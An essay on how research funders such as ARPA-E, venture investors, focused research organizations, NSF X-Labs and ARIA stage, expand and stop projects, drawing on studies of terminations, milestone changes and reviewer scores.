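A red rating tends to last, but many projects recover. If each rating depended only on the previous one, a red project that continued for another year would have a 26 per cent chance of staying red and a 28 per cent chance of turning green.

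Two things make recovery look easier than it is. Projects that managers ended while red have no next quarter, so the table leaves out the most hopeless cases. A project can also turn green because the manager has changed its milestones. When a team misses a milestone, she tries to find out why, and may lower, postpone or drop it if it was too ambitious. If the team reached it easily, she may make later ones harder. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database doesn't record changes to the wording or date of an existing milestone.

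Federal law requires ARPA-E's managers to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6 per cent, and 22 of those were rated red at the end. The National Academies call all 440 "completed", but they also count only 234 projects as finished by the end of 2015. If 234 is the right total, the share ended early is about 11 per cent.

ARPA-E managers let most struggling projects continue. About 39 per cent of projects had at least one quarter rated red, and roughly three in four of those, or more, ran to the end. Some had several red quarters in a row and still recovered. ARPA-E has no rule that two red quarters end a project, and the National Academies see a benefit in this, because a lead researcher's short illness can cause a bad half-year.

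The battery manager stopped nine of her ten teams, but ARPA-E's managers stop about one in ten projects or fewer, so they threaten cuts far more often than they make them. This may be partly because of how the agency pays for projects. Congress could reduce its budget to nothing in any year, so ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of a project when it begins, often three years' worth. An ARPA-E manager has therefore already committed her money when she decides whether to stop a project, whereas the funder in the 110-unit example still had most of hers free at the gate.

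### More time, and a little more money

ARPA-E changed budgets and deadlines much more often than it ended projects, usually adding money or time. Across 165 completed projects in Goldstein and Kearney's 2024 paper, the average length rose 23 per cent, from 2.2 years to 2.7, and the average award rose 11 per cent, from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. The average project therefore had slightly less to spend per year than planned.

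*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) treats managers' choices as real options to abandon, shrink or expand a project. Managers often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Azoulay and colleagues, summarizing the same research, add that projects with good ratings were likely to get bigger budgets and that those that missed major milestones were far more likely to be ended. Overall, managers put most of their effort into rescuing weak projects and less into expanding strong ones. Successive halving instead gives all the money it saves to the leading projects.

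Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects with a reduced budget or a shortened timeline produced fewer short-term results, such as papers and patents, than other projects that ended up about the same size. This supports the managers' judgement only weakly, because we would expect the same pattern whether they cut the right projects or cut at random. A team that planned for three years and lost the third may be left with half-finished results, while a team that always planned for two years will have timed its papers to fit.

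### Reluctance to stop

Managers may keep weak projects because they see something in them that the ratings miss, or because stopping a project is unpleasant. If attachment were the main reason, new managers should stop more weak projects, since they have no personal stake in their predecessors' choices. About 70 per cent of ARPA-E projects changed managers partway through, and the National Academies found no relationship between a change of manager and early termination. But the data included only 25 terminations, so the analysis could easily have missed a relationship.

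Venture capital offers a harder test because investors want their money back. They usually fund a young company in rounds and decide before each round whether to continue. The economist Paul Gompers studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995). He found that investors checked more often on companies that had fewer physical assets and did more research, whose progress is hardest for outsiders to judge.

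Funders have good reason to wait for evidence. William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf report in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014) that about 55 per cent of the American start-ups that received venture money between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss. About 6 per cent returned more than five times the investment and produced around half of all the proceeds. At one large venture firm, the scores partners gave companies when they first invested had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the eventual results. The firm had already rejected the companies it thought hopeless, which lowers the correlation. But among ten companies that passed, picking the one with the highest score would improve the expected result by only about 0.15 standard deviations over picking at random.

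Even so, these investors find it hard to stop. In *Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (2007), the management scholar Isin Guler combined interviews with records of American venture investments and found that a firm became less likely to end an investment the more rounds it had already paid for, even though the prospects of a good return were declining. Partners had defended the company to their colleagues, and other investors expected the firm to keep contributing. A government program manager would also have to explain a cut to her director and perhaps to a member of Congress. If people with their own profits at stake are slow to stop, ARPA-E's 6 to 11 per cent probably reflects some reluctance as well as patience.

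Projects are even harder to stop when they continue unless somebody objects. With a DARPA contract option, the team's funding ends unless somebody decides to spend more, so anyone who wants the project to continue has to justify it.

### Picking against the reviewers

ARPA-E has also opened its files on how it chooses projects. In a 2024 paper, Goldstein and Kearney found that about half of the funded projects would have been rejected if proposals had been chosen by reviewers' scores. They studied 1,216 full proposals to the agency's targeted programs, of which managers selected 31 per cent. If a program funded nine proposals, for example, they counted how many of those nine scored below the ninth-highest score.

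| Proposals ranked by | Funded projects below the line |
|---|---|
| Average score | 55% |
| Lowest score | 52% |
| Highest score | 47% |

Managers gave the scores some weight, since a smaller share of winners fell below the line than the 69 per cent or so expected if they had ignored the scores completely. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. Managers also favoured proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, and a single low score did little to deter them. They were more likely to choose a proposal that reviewers called "creative" than another with the same average score, though reviewers seldom used the word.

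Goldstein and Kearney then compared the winners below the line with those above it, using the 165 completed projects. Overall, 45 per cent of projects had led to a publication, 42 per cent to a patent application and 32 per cent to some commercial step, such as private investment or a new company. The two groups did about equally well, but the sample was small. The low scorers could have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to produce a publication. However, projects with a low minimum score were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application, so a harsh reviewer may sometimes have been right.

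The data do not show how the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E turned down would have done. If they would have produced twice as much as the funded projects, the managers chose poorly, and the data would not reveal it. The paper discloses that Kearney invests with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, although the results are stated too cautiously to look like advertising.

### The cuts nobody checks

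The same gap affects terminated projects. They stop reporting to ARPA-E, so nobody counts how many were cut wrongly. The 2017 assessment concluded that the agency was making progress towards its goals but that it was too soon to expect it to have met them. The committee, quoted by Marrison, valued knowledge of "research pathways that should not be pursued further". Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reports that the committee also advised ARPA-E to compile lessons from all its projects, including terminated ones. Such a record would show why managers stopped each project, but someone would have to follow up years later to find out whether they were right.

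Evaluators have mostly looked at the projects that continued. The National Academies' second review, published in 2026, found that ARPA-E had given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects. The projects produced at least 173 new companies, which have raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Mother Jones puts additional funding at over $20 billion, which may include sources other than private equity. It also reports that funded projects were much more likely to get patents and investment than those ARPA-E rejected, and that about 40 per cent of grants led other companies to copy a technology that the grant had helped to prove.

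The comparison with rejected projects is better than no comparison, but managers choose the projects they expect to do well, so some of the difference would exist without the money. Studies that compare ARPA-E's start-ups with other clean energy start-ups have mixed results. *ARPA-E* (2017), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the agency, found that ARPA-E's start-ups raise more private capital. Goldstein and three colleagues concluded in 2020 that ARPA-E's start-ups were more innovative than the others but might still face an investment gap. Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* reports an ARPA-E spokesperson's objection that the 2020 study left out start-ups that grew out of university research.

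Success also takes longer to appear than a project lasts. Fervo, which drills deep wells to make electricity from the Earth's heat, had ARPA-E support as early as 2019 but went public only in 2026. If a manager had stopped funding a similar company in its second year, none of these totals would reflect the loss.

An agency could measure its wrong cuts by funding some failing projects, chosen at random, to the end. Several agencies would have to pool their cases to get enough. ARPA-E marked 25 projects for termination, and a coin toss for each would spare about 12 or 13. If one in ten of those would have succeeded, ARPA-E should expect about one success, but could easily get none or three by chance. A cheaper method is to look up every terminated team five or ten years later and see whether it found other money and what it achieved. This would miss good projects that ended for lack of funds,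 so it could show only a minimum number of wrong cuts.

### A small first award and a large second one

*Financing Innovation* (2017), by the New York University economist Sabrina Howell, compares winners and similar losers in a Department of Energy grant program for small firms. Phase 1 pays about $150,000 to test an idea. About two years later, winners can apply for Phase 2, worth up to $1 million. In each competition, officials rank the applicants, and a separate decision fixes how many the department can fund. Firms just above and just below the cutoff are therefore much alike, so differences in what happens to them afterwards mostly reflect the grant.

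A Phase 1 award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent, and also increased its patents and revenue. Howell attributes this to the prototype the money paid for, rather than to the prestige of winning. The much larger Phase 2 award had little or no effect on venture funding. One reason is that more than a third of Phase 1 winners never applied for it, and some of the strongest had already found private money. Howell suggests that the department move money from Phase 2 to more Phase 1 awards.

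This is good evidence for seed projects, since a small grant for a test changed firms' outcomes. The result for the second phase depends on private investors being willing to take over the winners. Where there are none, the firms that do best at the first gate would still need the funder's money, and stopping at small awards would leave them without it. Howell's method also can't be used directly to judge terminations at ARPA-E, because the agency doesn't rank its projects and stop those below a line.

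### How the threat of a cut changes the work

Gates affect which projects survive, and they may also change what researchers try. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) explains why with a mathematical model in which an employer pays someone who can either use a familiar method or explore a new one. The simplest version of the model has two periods.

Suppose a researcher has two periods and wants as many successes as possible. The familiar method succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The new method has a 45 per cent chance of always working and otherwise never works, so one trial reveals which. If she tries the new method and it fails, she can go back to the familiar one.

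| | Expected successes, no cut | Expected successes, funding ends after a first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20 | 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 |
| Try the new method first | 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.23 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |

If a first failure won't end her funding, the researcher should try the new method. It is less likely to work at first, but she can use what she learns in the second period. If a first failure would end her funding, she couldn't use what it taught her, so the familiar method becomes the better choice. Manso concluded that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to pay for long-term success. Strict termination rules suit work in which the researcher should apply known methods well.

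Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso compared Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) scientists with holders of ordinary grants, partly to test this idea. HHMI appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and phases out funding for those it doesn't renew. The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on grants from the National Institutes of Health. It weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record matched that of the HHMI scientists.

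The HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than expected from the matched group, and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than any of their own earlier work. Greater talent alone should have led to fewer of these failures, whereas a rise in both successes and failures would be expected if the scientists were taking bigger risks. However, HHMI chose its scientists for their promise, which their earlier record may not fully capture, and gave them generous funding as well as freedom. The study can't separate the effect of patience from the effect of money.

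Azoulay and colleagues argue that at an ARPA-style agency the manager does the exploring, which fits Goldstein and Kearney's findings. Managers chose creative and disputed proposals, and because they served only a few years, they had little to gain from a safe record. But a manager who picks a risky project still has to get the team to do the risky part. In the example, a researcher on a risky project whose funding depends on an early success will pass her gate by quietly using the familiar method.

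Her manager can avoid this by changing the milestone. If it is to find out whether the new method works, the researcher passes whether the answer is yes or no, and exploring is again worth 1.23 to her. ARPA-E's reviews already work partly this way, since the staff try to learn what a team has found out as well as whether it met the target. Tether's dated go/no-go milestones at DARPA left less room for that. But to pass teams for informative failures, the manager has to be able to tell a well-run experiment that failed from a badly run one, and she has to keep paying people who have so far shown her only what doesn't work.

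## Focused research organizations: staged funding for a single team

A focused research organization (FRO) gives one team enough money for several years of work on one product, which removes most of the pressure to choose safe work to pass the next gate. But the funder makes her biggest decision at the start and has no second team to compare with the first.

### The problems FROs are meant for

After trying to start several large brain-mapping projects, Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and others at MIT began to think about gaps in scientific funding more broadly, according to MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*. In 2020 Marblestone and Rodriques proposed FROs in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group. The next year Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research to launch FROs.

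Their favourite example of the kind of tool scientists need is cheap DNA sequencing. Over two decades the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and biologists found uses for it that nobody had predicted. Many smaller tools could have a similar effect in their own fields, but neither universities nor companies have much reason to build them. The Federation of American Scientists argues that academic careers reward publishable results more than work in large mixed teams. Companies can't easily profit from tools they give away.

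*Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a 2022 comment in Nature by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, proposed non-profits with full-time scientists, engineers and executives, and total funding of $20 million to $100 million over about five years. Each would pursue milestones fixed in advance, such as a tenfold improvement in the resolution of a measuring system. In practice, Convergent has looked for projects that need 10 to 30 staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years, according to Marblestone and Gamick's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*. A $35 million FRO that lasts five years spends $7 million a year. A standard National Institutes of Health grant gives one lead researcher around $600,000 a year, according to the Institute for Progress' *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*.

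A FRO is also supposed to end. Convergent asks founders to plan from the start whether their tool will pass to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company. Rodriques says the original guideline was five years of funding up front, after which the FRO should "spin down or spin out", though he would allow three or seven years if the mission needed them. When the term is over, funding stops without a cancellation, as it does when a DARPA option lapses.

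### Choosing before launch

Marblestone and Gamick guess that science has 100 to 200 gaps that would suit a FRO. Convergent had launched ten by late 2025, so most of the cutting happens while the candidates are still ideas. Its staff ask scientists what their field is missing, work out how a new tool would reach its users, and then discard any project that an existing institution could do. Marblestone says outside experts have reviewed all of Convergent's FROs, but he doesn't want a committee to design them.

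ARIA paid Convergent to do this in Britain. An open call drew more than 90 proposals within weeks, and five founding teams joined a six-month residency to develop their plans. ARIA chose two of them for what it calls anchor funding, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

The two winners launched in April 2026. Meridial received £14 million to build microscopes that can follow the connections between brain cells in living animals over long periods. Echo Labs received £7 million to measure ecosystems and forecast how they will change (ARIA, *Designing organisations for unsolved problems*, 2026). The smaller award is well below Convergent's usual minimum of $20 million.

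The residency resembles a seed project, but it mainly tests a plan. ARIA credits it with helping teams turn ambitious roadmaps into organizational plans that a funder could back. In six months a funder can learn whether the founders can recruit, budget and explain their work, but probably not whether a microscope will track the same connections for a year. The venture firm whose partners scored companies before investing was also judging plans and people, and its scores predicted very little.

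Marblestone and Gamick seem aware of the gap. They want funding for what would ordinarily be called a seed project, with just enough money to work on the first technical problems and learn whether a full-sized FRO is practical.

### Changing course after launch

Convergent at first copied DARPA's milestones, setting numerical targets years ahead. Marblestone and Gamick found that they couldn't forecast the right targets so early. They also couldn't use start-up metrics, such as growth in users or revenue, because these are poor indicators of progress on a research tool.

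They now advise FROs to keep one clear long-term goal and revise the near-term goals several times a year. Go/no-go points test whether the project's premise holds, and may justify what they call "preemptive abandonment". Intermediate milestones between these points help the team decide whether to keep its current method or switch to another.

After launch, much of the cutting therefore consists of dropping technical approaches within one team. For example, an FRO that wants a cheaper way to label brain cells could try three dyes in the first year and keep the best. The chemists who worked on the other two would move to that one, so the cut would be far less disruptive than when a university group loses its grant and breaks up. But the people who chose the approaches also decide when to drop them, and they may be as slow to do so as venture partners are to drop a company they championed.

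Convergent could push them, because it sits on the FROs' boards and deals with their funders. Marblestone and Gamick say it holds teams to their most critical milestones and also helps them argue for changes of plan. These two jobs can conflict. Convergent also chose the team, and its reputation depends on the FROs doing well, so a funder who relies on it for a candid warning is taking a risk.

A real go/no-go point could let a funder support considerably more sound projects with the same money. Suppose a FRO costs $50 million, and the first $10 million will show whether its premise is sound, which is as likely as not. If the funder never stops a FRO, $250 million pays for five, of which 2.5 on average have a sound premise. If the funder stops the unsound ones, each FRO costs $30 million on average, and the same money starts about eight, of which four on average are sound. The funder would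 run short if five or more of the eight were sound, which would happen more than a third of the time.

Staged funding is difficult because founders want the whole sum promised at the start. Raising money is especially hard for a FRO halfway through its work, and Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible before launch. A funder could set aside the full amount and release it in stages, so that a team that passes each stage doesn't have to raise more money. ARPA-E does roughly this, but it seldom cuts off a team's funding.

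### What the first FROs have delivered

In December 2025 Marblestone listed results from FROs in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. He mostly didn't name the FROs responsible, but the aims in Convergent Research's portfolio list make it fairly clear which FRO produced which result.

| FRO | Aim | Result Marblestone reports |
|---|---|---|
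| EvE Bio | Map which drugs act on which targets in the body | The largest such map |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Analyse proteins on a much larger scale | 27-fold better cost-performance |
| E11 Bio | Cut the cost of mapping brain wiring a hundredfold | New methods that could make mapping a whole mammalian brain affordable |
| Forest Neurotech | Use ultrasound to build less invasive brain interfaces | Devices in human studies |
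| Cultivarium | Make more kinds of microbe usable in research | Automated labs for getting DNA into unfamiliar organisms |
| Lean FRO | Build software for checking mathematical proofs | Tools on which new AI companies rely |

These are real products, and some look hard to get from scattered grants. It is harder to judge how well the FROs met their plans, because Marblestone doesn't compare the results with the teams' original milestones. The only target he quantifies is the hundredfold one for brain mapping, and he gives no number for the result. The 27-fold gain would mean more if he had given the starting point and said how far prices fell elsewhere over the same years.

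He said that a small number of FROs had turned into new non-profits and that the first major commercial spinouts were coming soon. Neither he nor Gamick names a FRO that stopped early because its premise failed. With about ten launched, one or two such failures would be unsurprising and would show that the go/no-go points work. Both accounts come from founders, and neither cites an independent evaluation. Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

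### The National Science Foundation's X-Labs

The US government is trying a larger version. The National Science Foundation (NSF) previewed the program as Tech Labs in December 2025 and launched it as X-Labs in May 2026, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years. The name X-Labs comes from a proposal by Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for 25 independent labs that would each receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. NSF's teams will control their own staffing, partnerships and spending (Smith, 2026, *NSF Unveils $1.5B X-Labs Program to Accelerate Breakthrough Science, Quantum Innovation*).

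X-Labs has more formal gates than the early FROs. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call* describes a Phase 0 in which a team gets up to $1.5 million for nine to twelve months. NSF then makes a go/no-go selection, and a team that passes can receive up to $50 million a year for two to three years. Teams that meet their milestones may get a further phase. NSF ties every payment to documented progress.

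At the top rate, Phase 1 costs $100 million to $150 million a team, and a Phase 0 award costs about one per cent of that. NSF could fund 20 teams through Phase 0 for $30 million, or 2 per cent of its budget, but could take at most ten through a full Phase 1 at the top rate. Phase 0 therefore lets NSF start many teams for little money, but the teams spend it refining their concept, setting up governance and preparing to operate at full scale. Unless NSF also asks for a risky experiment, it will choose which teams get up to $150 million on much the same kind of evidence as ARIA got from the residency.

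NSF also wants X-Labs to produce platforms that private investors will take over, whereas a FRO exists to make something that companies wouldn't. Rodriques advised NSF to spend the money on work that is far from commercial or that teams will give away, since the private sector already does the rest well.

The program is running later than planned. In December 2025 NSF expected to select teams in the first half of 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics, but it issued its first call only in May. The first topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems. On 16 September NSF opened a third, on AI for physical systems such as robots, with proposals due by 7 January 2027, and previewed two more. Even a team funded on the day of the first call would not finish a nine-month Phase 0 before February 2027, so no one can yet know how strictly NSF will cut teams.

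Pierre Azoulay, writing in Science, doubts that government money is the right way to expand independent labs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026). His scepticism carries some weight because his study of Howard Hughes scientists favoured patient funding. Pacheco-Torgal's *The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale* (2026) summarizes what is apparently the same essay, which concedes that grants are bureaucratic and conservative but warns that institutes with block funding create unaccountable hierarchies and concentrations of power. A scientist with her own grant can take it elsewhere if she falls out with her director, but an X-Lab employee can't.

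Others worry that X-Labs takes money from ordinary research. NSF has cancelled or suspended roughly 1,400 grants since early 2025, and it made about 8,800 new research grants that fiscal year, down from 11,000 the year before, according to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’* (2026). Daniel Correa, the Federation's chief executive, replies that X-Labs uses the budget of the directorate that runs it and accounts for only about two per cent of NSF's research spending. That answers the charge that NSF took the money from university grants, but it doesn't show that X-Labs is the best use of $150 million a year while NSF is making fewer of those grants.

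### One team or several

The best argument for a single team is that some products are not worth building in pieces. Ten labs with $3 million each could produce ten partial maps of how drugs act, made with methods too different for anyone to combine the results. When the product is a shared standard, rival teams can do harm by splitting the field between competing versions.

With only one team, the funder can't tell a weak team from a hard problem. If a FRO reaches half its target after three years, she doesn't know whether better engineers would have reached all of it. A second team would help her judge, but it would double the cost. She can get part of the benefit by comparing the FRO's results with the best outside method at every review. Rodriques wants FROs to publish early and talk to funders even when they don't need money, because he thinks fast feedback improves the work. This would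 also help the funder judge the team.

Cheap seed projects suit a funder who doesn't know which method will work. An FRO makes more sense when she is fairly sure that something can be built but unsure whether anyone will do the engineering. Marblestone similarly tells would-be founders to say what they will build, not merely propose to "investigate a question".

### Formal verification and AI safety

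Lean FRO works on the software closest to alignment research. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Convergent chose it early, on a hunch that mathematics lacked good infrastructure. AI developers then found Lean useful because a system that writes proofs needs a reliable way to check them. Marblestone says companies worth more than $1 billion were built partly with these tools. A milestone based only on Lean's usefulness to mathematicians would not have measured much of that value.

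The same method can check proofs about software, which could make programs more secure. Groups working on formal verification of AI systems can share Lean's checker rather than waste effort building their own, but Lean can't help them define "safe".

None of the ten FROs on Convergent's list works mainly on AI safety. Convergent categorizes two of them as AI, but one maps brain circuits and the other builds computer models of the human mind. ARIA's call invited proposals on mathematics for safe AI, and one concept in the residency was a system for governing AI through the hardware it runs on. Neither winner works on AI safety, although ARIA (2024) had also announced plans for a separate £18 million grant for a new AI organization. Marblestone and Gamick say they are looking into FROs for controlling AI systems.

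Such a FRO would have trouble hiring. Marblestone and Gamick report that FROs attract very good people but struggle to match large technology companies for some of the best-paid jobs, and those companies are the main employers of people who can train and study advanced AI. It would also need a definite product, such as a proof checker or a shared set of tests. Most alignment approaches are not yet developed enough to define one, and several small awards would probably suit them better.

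## How ARIA seeds, expands and stops research

Besides funding the FROs Meridial and Echo Labs, ARIA funds many small projects and runs multi-year programs much like DARPA's. By the end of March 2026, it had 86 staff and 15 approved programs and was funding more than 200 research teams.

### From an opportunity space to a contract

An ARIA Programme Director first defines an opportunity space, an area of research that she thinks is important, neglected and ripe for a breakthrough. One such space, Bioenergetic Engineering, covers tools for changing how cells handle energy. Within her space, the director can fund opportunity seeds of up to £500,000 or a program, which is a set of larger projects that serve one goal she chooses.

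Before launching a program, an ARIA program director publishes a thesis that sets out the goal and the reasons for pursuing it now. According to ARIA's *Reporting and policies*, staff then collect reactions through workshops and public calls for feedback. If its executives approve the program, ARIA issues a call for proposals. Applicants first send a concept paper with a rough cost, and only shortlisted applicants have to prepare a full budget. ARIA staff may not meet applicants one-to-one while a call is open, and rejected applicants get no feedback. Outside experts may review the proposals, but ARIA's board members never see them.

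Precision Mitochondria, the program in Bioenergetic Engineering, aims to make it possible to edit the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. ARIA's purchasing list (2025) includes £55 million for the program, to fund 10 to 15 projects lasting six months to five years. The average project would receive £3.7 million to £5.5 million, about seven to eleven times the largest seed.

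Like DARPA, ARIA divides programs into technical areas, and it can issue separate funding calls for them. A director who does this can hold back some money until she sees early results, then change direction without ending anyone's contract. A later list from ARIA (2026) includes a second call, worth £13.45 million, for Forecasting Tipping Points, a program on early warning of abrupt changes in the climate. The call's stated purpose is "to pivot funding and strengthen collaboration" so that the program moves towards its goal.

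### What the law says about failure

A clause headed "tolerance to failure" in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 allows ARIA to "give particular weight" to research that could bring significant benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, writes in its annual report that the Act mandates a high appetite for risk, but the clause only permits ARIA to favour such research.

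Because of the clause, critics can't reasonably complain that ARIA went beyond its purpose by funding a project that was unlikely to work and then failed. The clause doesn't excuse careless management, and ARIA still has to answer to parliamentary committees and the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. The chief executive is responsible for using the money properly, and Parliament approves a spending limit each year.

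The government appointed ARIA's first chief executive, but the chair now proposes candidates, and the minister can refuse one only on national security grounds.

Under its own rules, ARIA accepts high risk in the results of its programs and projects, but only low risk in safety, security, financial control, legal compliance and environmental damage.

### Reviewing and cutting

In 2025–26 ARIA began evaluating every program once a year, partly to decide where to invest next. It also set benchmarks for projects so that staff can spot slow progress sooner. Teams report every quarter, and ARIA answered 96 per cent of the reports within 30 working days, so a team in trouble could wait about six weeks for a reply.

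ARIA says its model depends on directors being free to cut projects and move money at short notice. However, it added "Portfolio management too passive" to its list of top strategic risks for the year, and the annual reviews are one of its remedies for that risk. This suggests ARIA's leaders worry more about keeping weak work going than about stopping good work too soon.

ARIA has a rule that should make projects easier to stop. If it has agreed to pay for a student's whole PhD and then ends the project early, it keeps paying the student, who works out a new topic with her supervisor. A director can therefore stop the project without cutting off the student's income.

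ARIA spent £152.3 million in 2025–26, against a limit of £183.9 million, and says it doesn't aim to spend the full limit. If a director had to use up her budget by the end of the financial year, she would have little reason to stop a project late in the year. However, ARIA acknowledges that spending too little or too much can disrupt budgets elsewhere in government.

ARIA missed its limit by 17 per cent, but that doesn't tell us how much it cut. A young agency also underspends when teams start late or take months to hire. The accounts give a better clue:

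| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | £30.7m | £152.3m |
| Spending on research and development | £16.5m | £128.5m |
| New funding agreements signed | £295m | £221m |
| Value of agreements active at the end of the year | £295.0m | £514.1m |

The total value of ARIA's active agreements rose from £295 million to £514.1 million during 2025–26. It would have reached about £516 million if none had ended, so agreements worth only about £2 million seem to have ended. Some of those were seed projects that finished as planned, the first in May 2025. ARIA could have stopped more if it enlarged other agreements and didn't count the increases as new. Otherwise, it is very unlikely to have ended any large project that year.

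That isn't necessarily a bad sign. Most of the projects were in their first or second year, and ARIA can save money by not signing a planned agreement, which these figures would not show. But ARIA's performance review for the year doesn't name or count any projects that it stopped, though it lists stopping programs among its normal tools.

### Two expansions

The same report gives much more detail about expanding research. Scaling Compute, one of ARIA's first two programs, looks for much cheaper ways to run AI. In February 2026 ARIA announced £50 million for a follow-on, the Scaling Inference Lab (inference means running a trained AI model), and says this doubled its investment. A company called CommonAI will build complete racks of AI hardware that start-ups can plug their own new components into.

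The lab lets several start-ups show that their hardware works, so ARIA doesn't have to choose one yet, as it would with a scale-up. If they all ran the same tasks on the same racks, ARIA could also compare their results.

Clifford says ARIA expanded its work where "technical progress and community response" were promising. He and the chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, give no test results from Scaling Compute in their statements. Community response is a poor guide to whether a new chip will work, but it matters here because a lab for start-ups needs start-ups that want to use it.

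The other expansion is in brain technology. ARIA already had a program on devices that connect to the brain, and it has added a second, Massively Scalable Neurotechnologies, under Programme Director Jacques Carolan. Its goal is to reach the brain without surgery through the skull, for example by using the body's own pathways. ARIA says it added programs "where early signals suggested exceptional promise", but it doesn't say what the signals were. According to ARIA's 2026 list, two of the new program's technical areas will get partners on three-year contracts, one worth £8.3 million and the other £1.3 million.

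Both expansions rely on a director ARIA already trusted, which saves time but makes the work depend on one person. When another director, Nicole Wheeler, went on extended leave, ARIA paused the program she was developing on tools to help groups make complex decisions. ARIA also changed parts of its Safeguarded AI program during the year.

### Twelve AI scientists

In 2025 ARIA ran a program closer to the imaginary battery program, with many cheap projects and a short deadline. It wanted to test AI scientists, systems that can propose a hypothesis, run experiments in an automated laboratory, interpret the results and choose the next step with little human help. *AI Scientist Call* (2025) says ARIA's mission needs "multiple shots on goals" and a high tolerance for failure. Teams could ask for up to £500,000 for at most nine months, according to C2D3's *AI Scientists Funding Call*, a notice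 to researchers in Cambridge.

The call drew 245 applications, the most ARIA had ever received. ARIA doubled the budget from £3 million to £6 million and chose 12 projects, about one in twenty. Its *AI in Science* page lists teams working on subjects including Alzheimer's drugs, battery ageing and materials for display screens.

ARIA gave each team two challenges, one its system should be able to solve and one it would probably struggle with. It wanted to see how the systems fail and whether they can recover when an experiment goes wrong. This is a sensible design for a seed project, because a team that could choose a single task would have reason to choose an easy one. Since ARIA expects the system to struggle with the second task, the team loses little by reporting a failure, and ARIA learns where the system's limits are. If a system fails the easier task, ARIA also has a clear reason to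 stop the project.

The design doesn't help ARIA compare the teams. A system that fails to find a better battery additive may be better than one that finds a vaccine target, because the two problems differ in difficulty. Ant Rowstron, ARIA's Chief AI Scientist, and his colleague Aayush Chadha wrote in June 2026 about creating a benchmark for AI scientists, which could eventually provide a common test.

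We know what happened to one of the twelve projects, a cancer vaccine project at the University of Oxford. In October 2026 the university announced that ARIA would give the project a further £8 million, according to Xinhua's *AI offers new route to cancer vaccines, but hurdles remain* (2026). That is at least sixteen times its first award, and more than ARIA spent on all twelve projects in the first round. The team will develop automated systems that make personalized vaccines close to patients, and it plans a small first trial in people.

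The evidence for this decision is encouraging but thin. A personalized cancer vaccine trains the immune system to attack a patient's own tumour, and the hard part is choosing which fragments of the tumour to target. Oxford reported that targets chosen by its AI could trigger measurable immune responses in early laboratory tests. Xinhua points out that this doesn't show that the vaccines would control cancer or help patients live longer.

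It also doesn't show that the system is faster than people, although the University of Oxford described the project at its launch as a test of whether AI and automation could significantly speed up the early stages of vaccine discovery. The team may have other results that answer this.

ARIA may also have had reasons to continue that had little to do with the test. A Times article that ARIA features on its *AI in Science* page calls the Oxford laboratory "sovereign", able to develop treatments without handing patient data or discoveries to Silicon Valley. That is a legitimate aim for a British agency, but it is not evidence of how well the system chooses vaccine targets.

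What happened to the other eleven projects is less clear. In June 2026 ARIA still listed all twelve as active. Teams were due to start by January, so their nine months should have ended by about October. ARIA's page has articles about individual projects, but no results for the whole group and no list of the projects it will continue. ARIA designed these projects to expose failures. If it publishes only the successes, other funders will have to pay to discover the same limits again.

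### Criticisms and ARIA's replies

ARIA's critics complain that nobody can tell whether it is working. ARIA says it was designed to have effects over a decade, and that it will measure success by the lives, industries and communities its work transforms. Meanwhile, the targets it reports on each year mostly concern its own operations. In 2025–26 they included three that ARIA could meet even if the research it funded produced nothing useful: launching seven programs (it launched eight), having directors consult a diverse range of people, and running the agency's operations well as it grew.

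Any funder of long-term research has this problem, but in the meantime ARIA could publish what each team had to show at each gate, what it did show and what ARIA decided. People could then check in ten years whether the early signals had been reliable.

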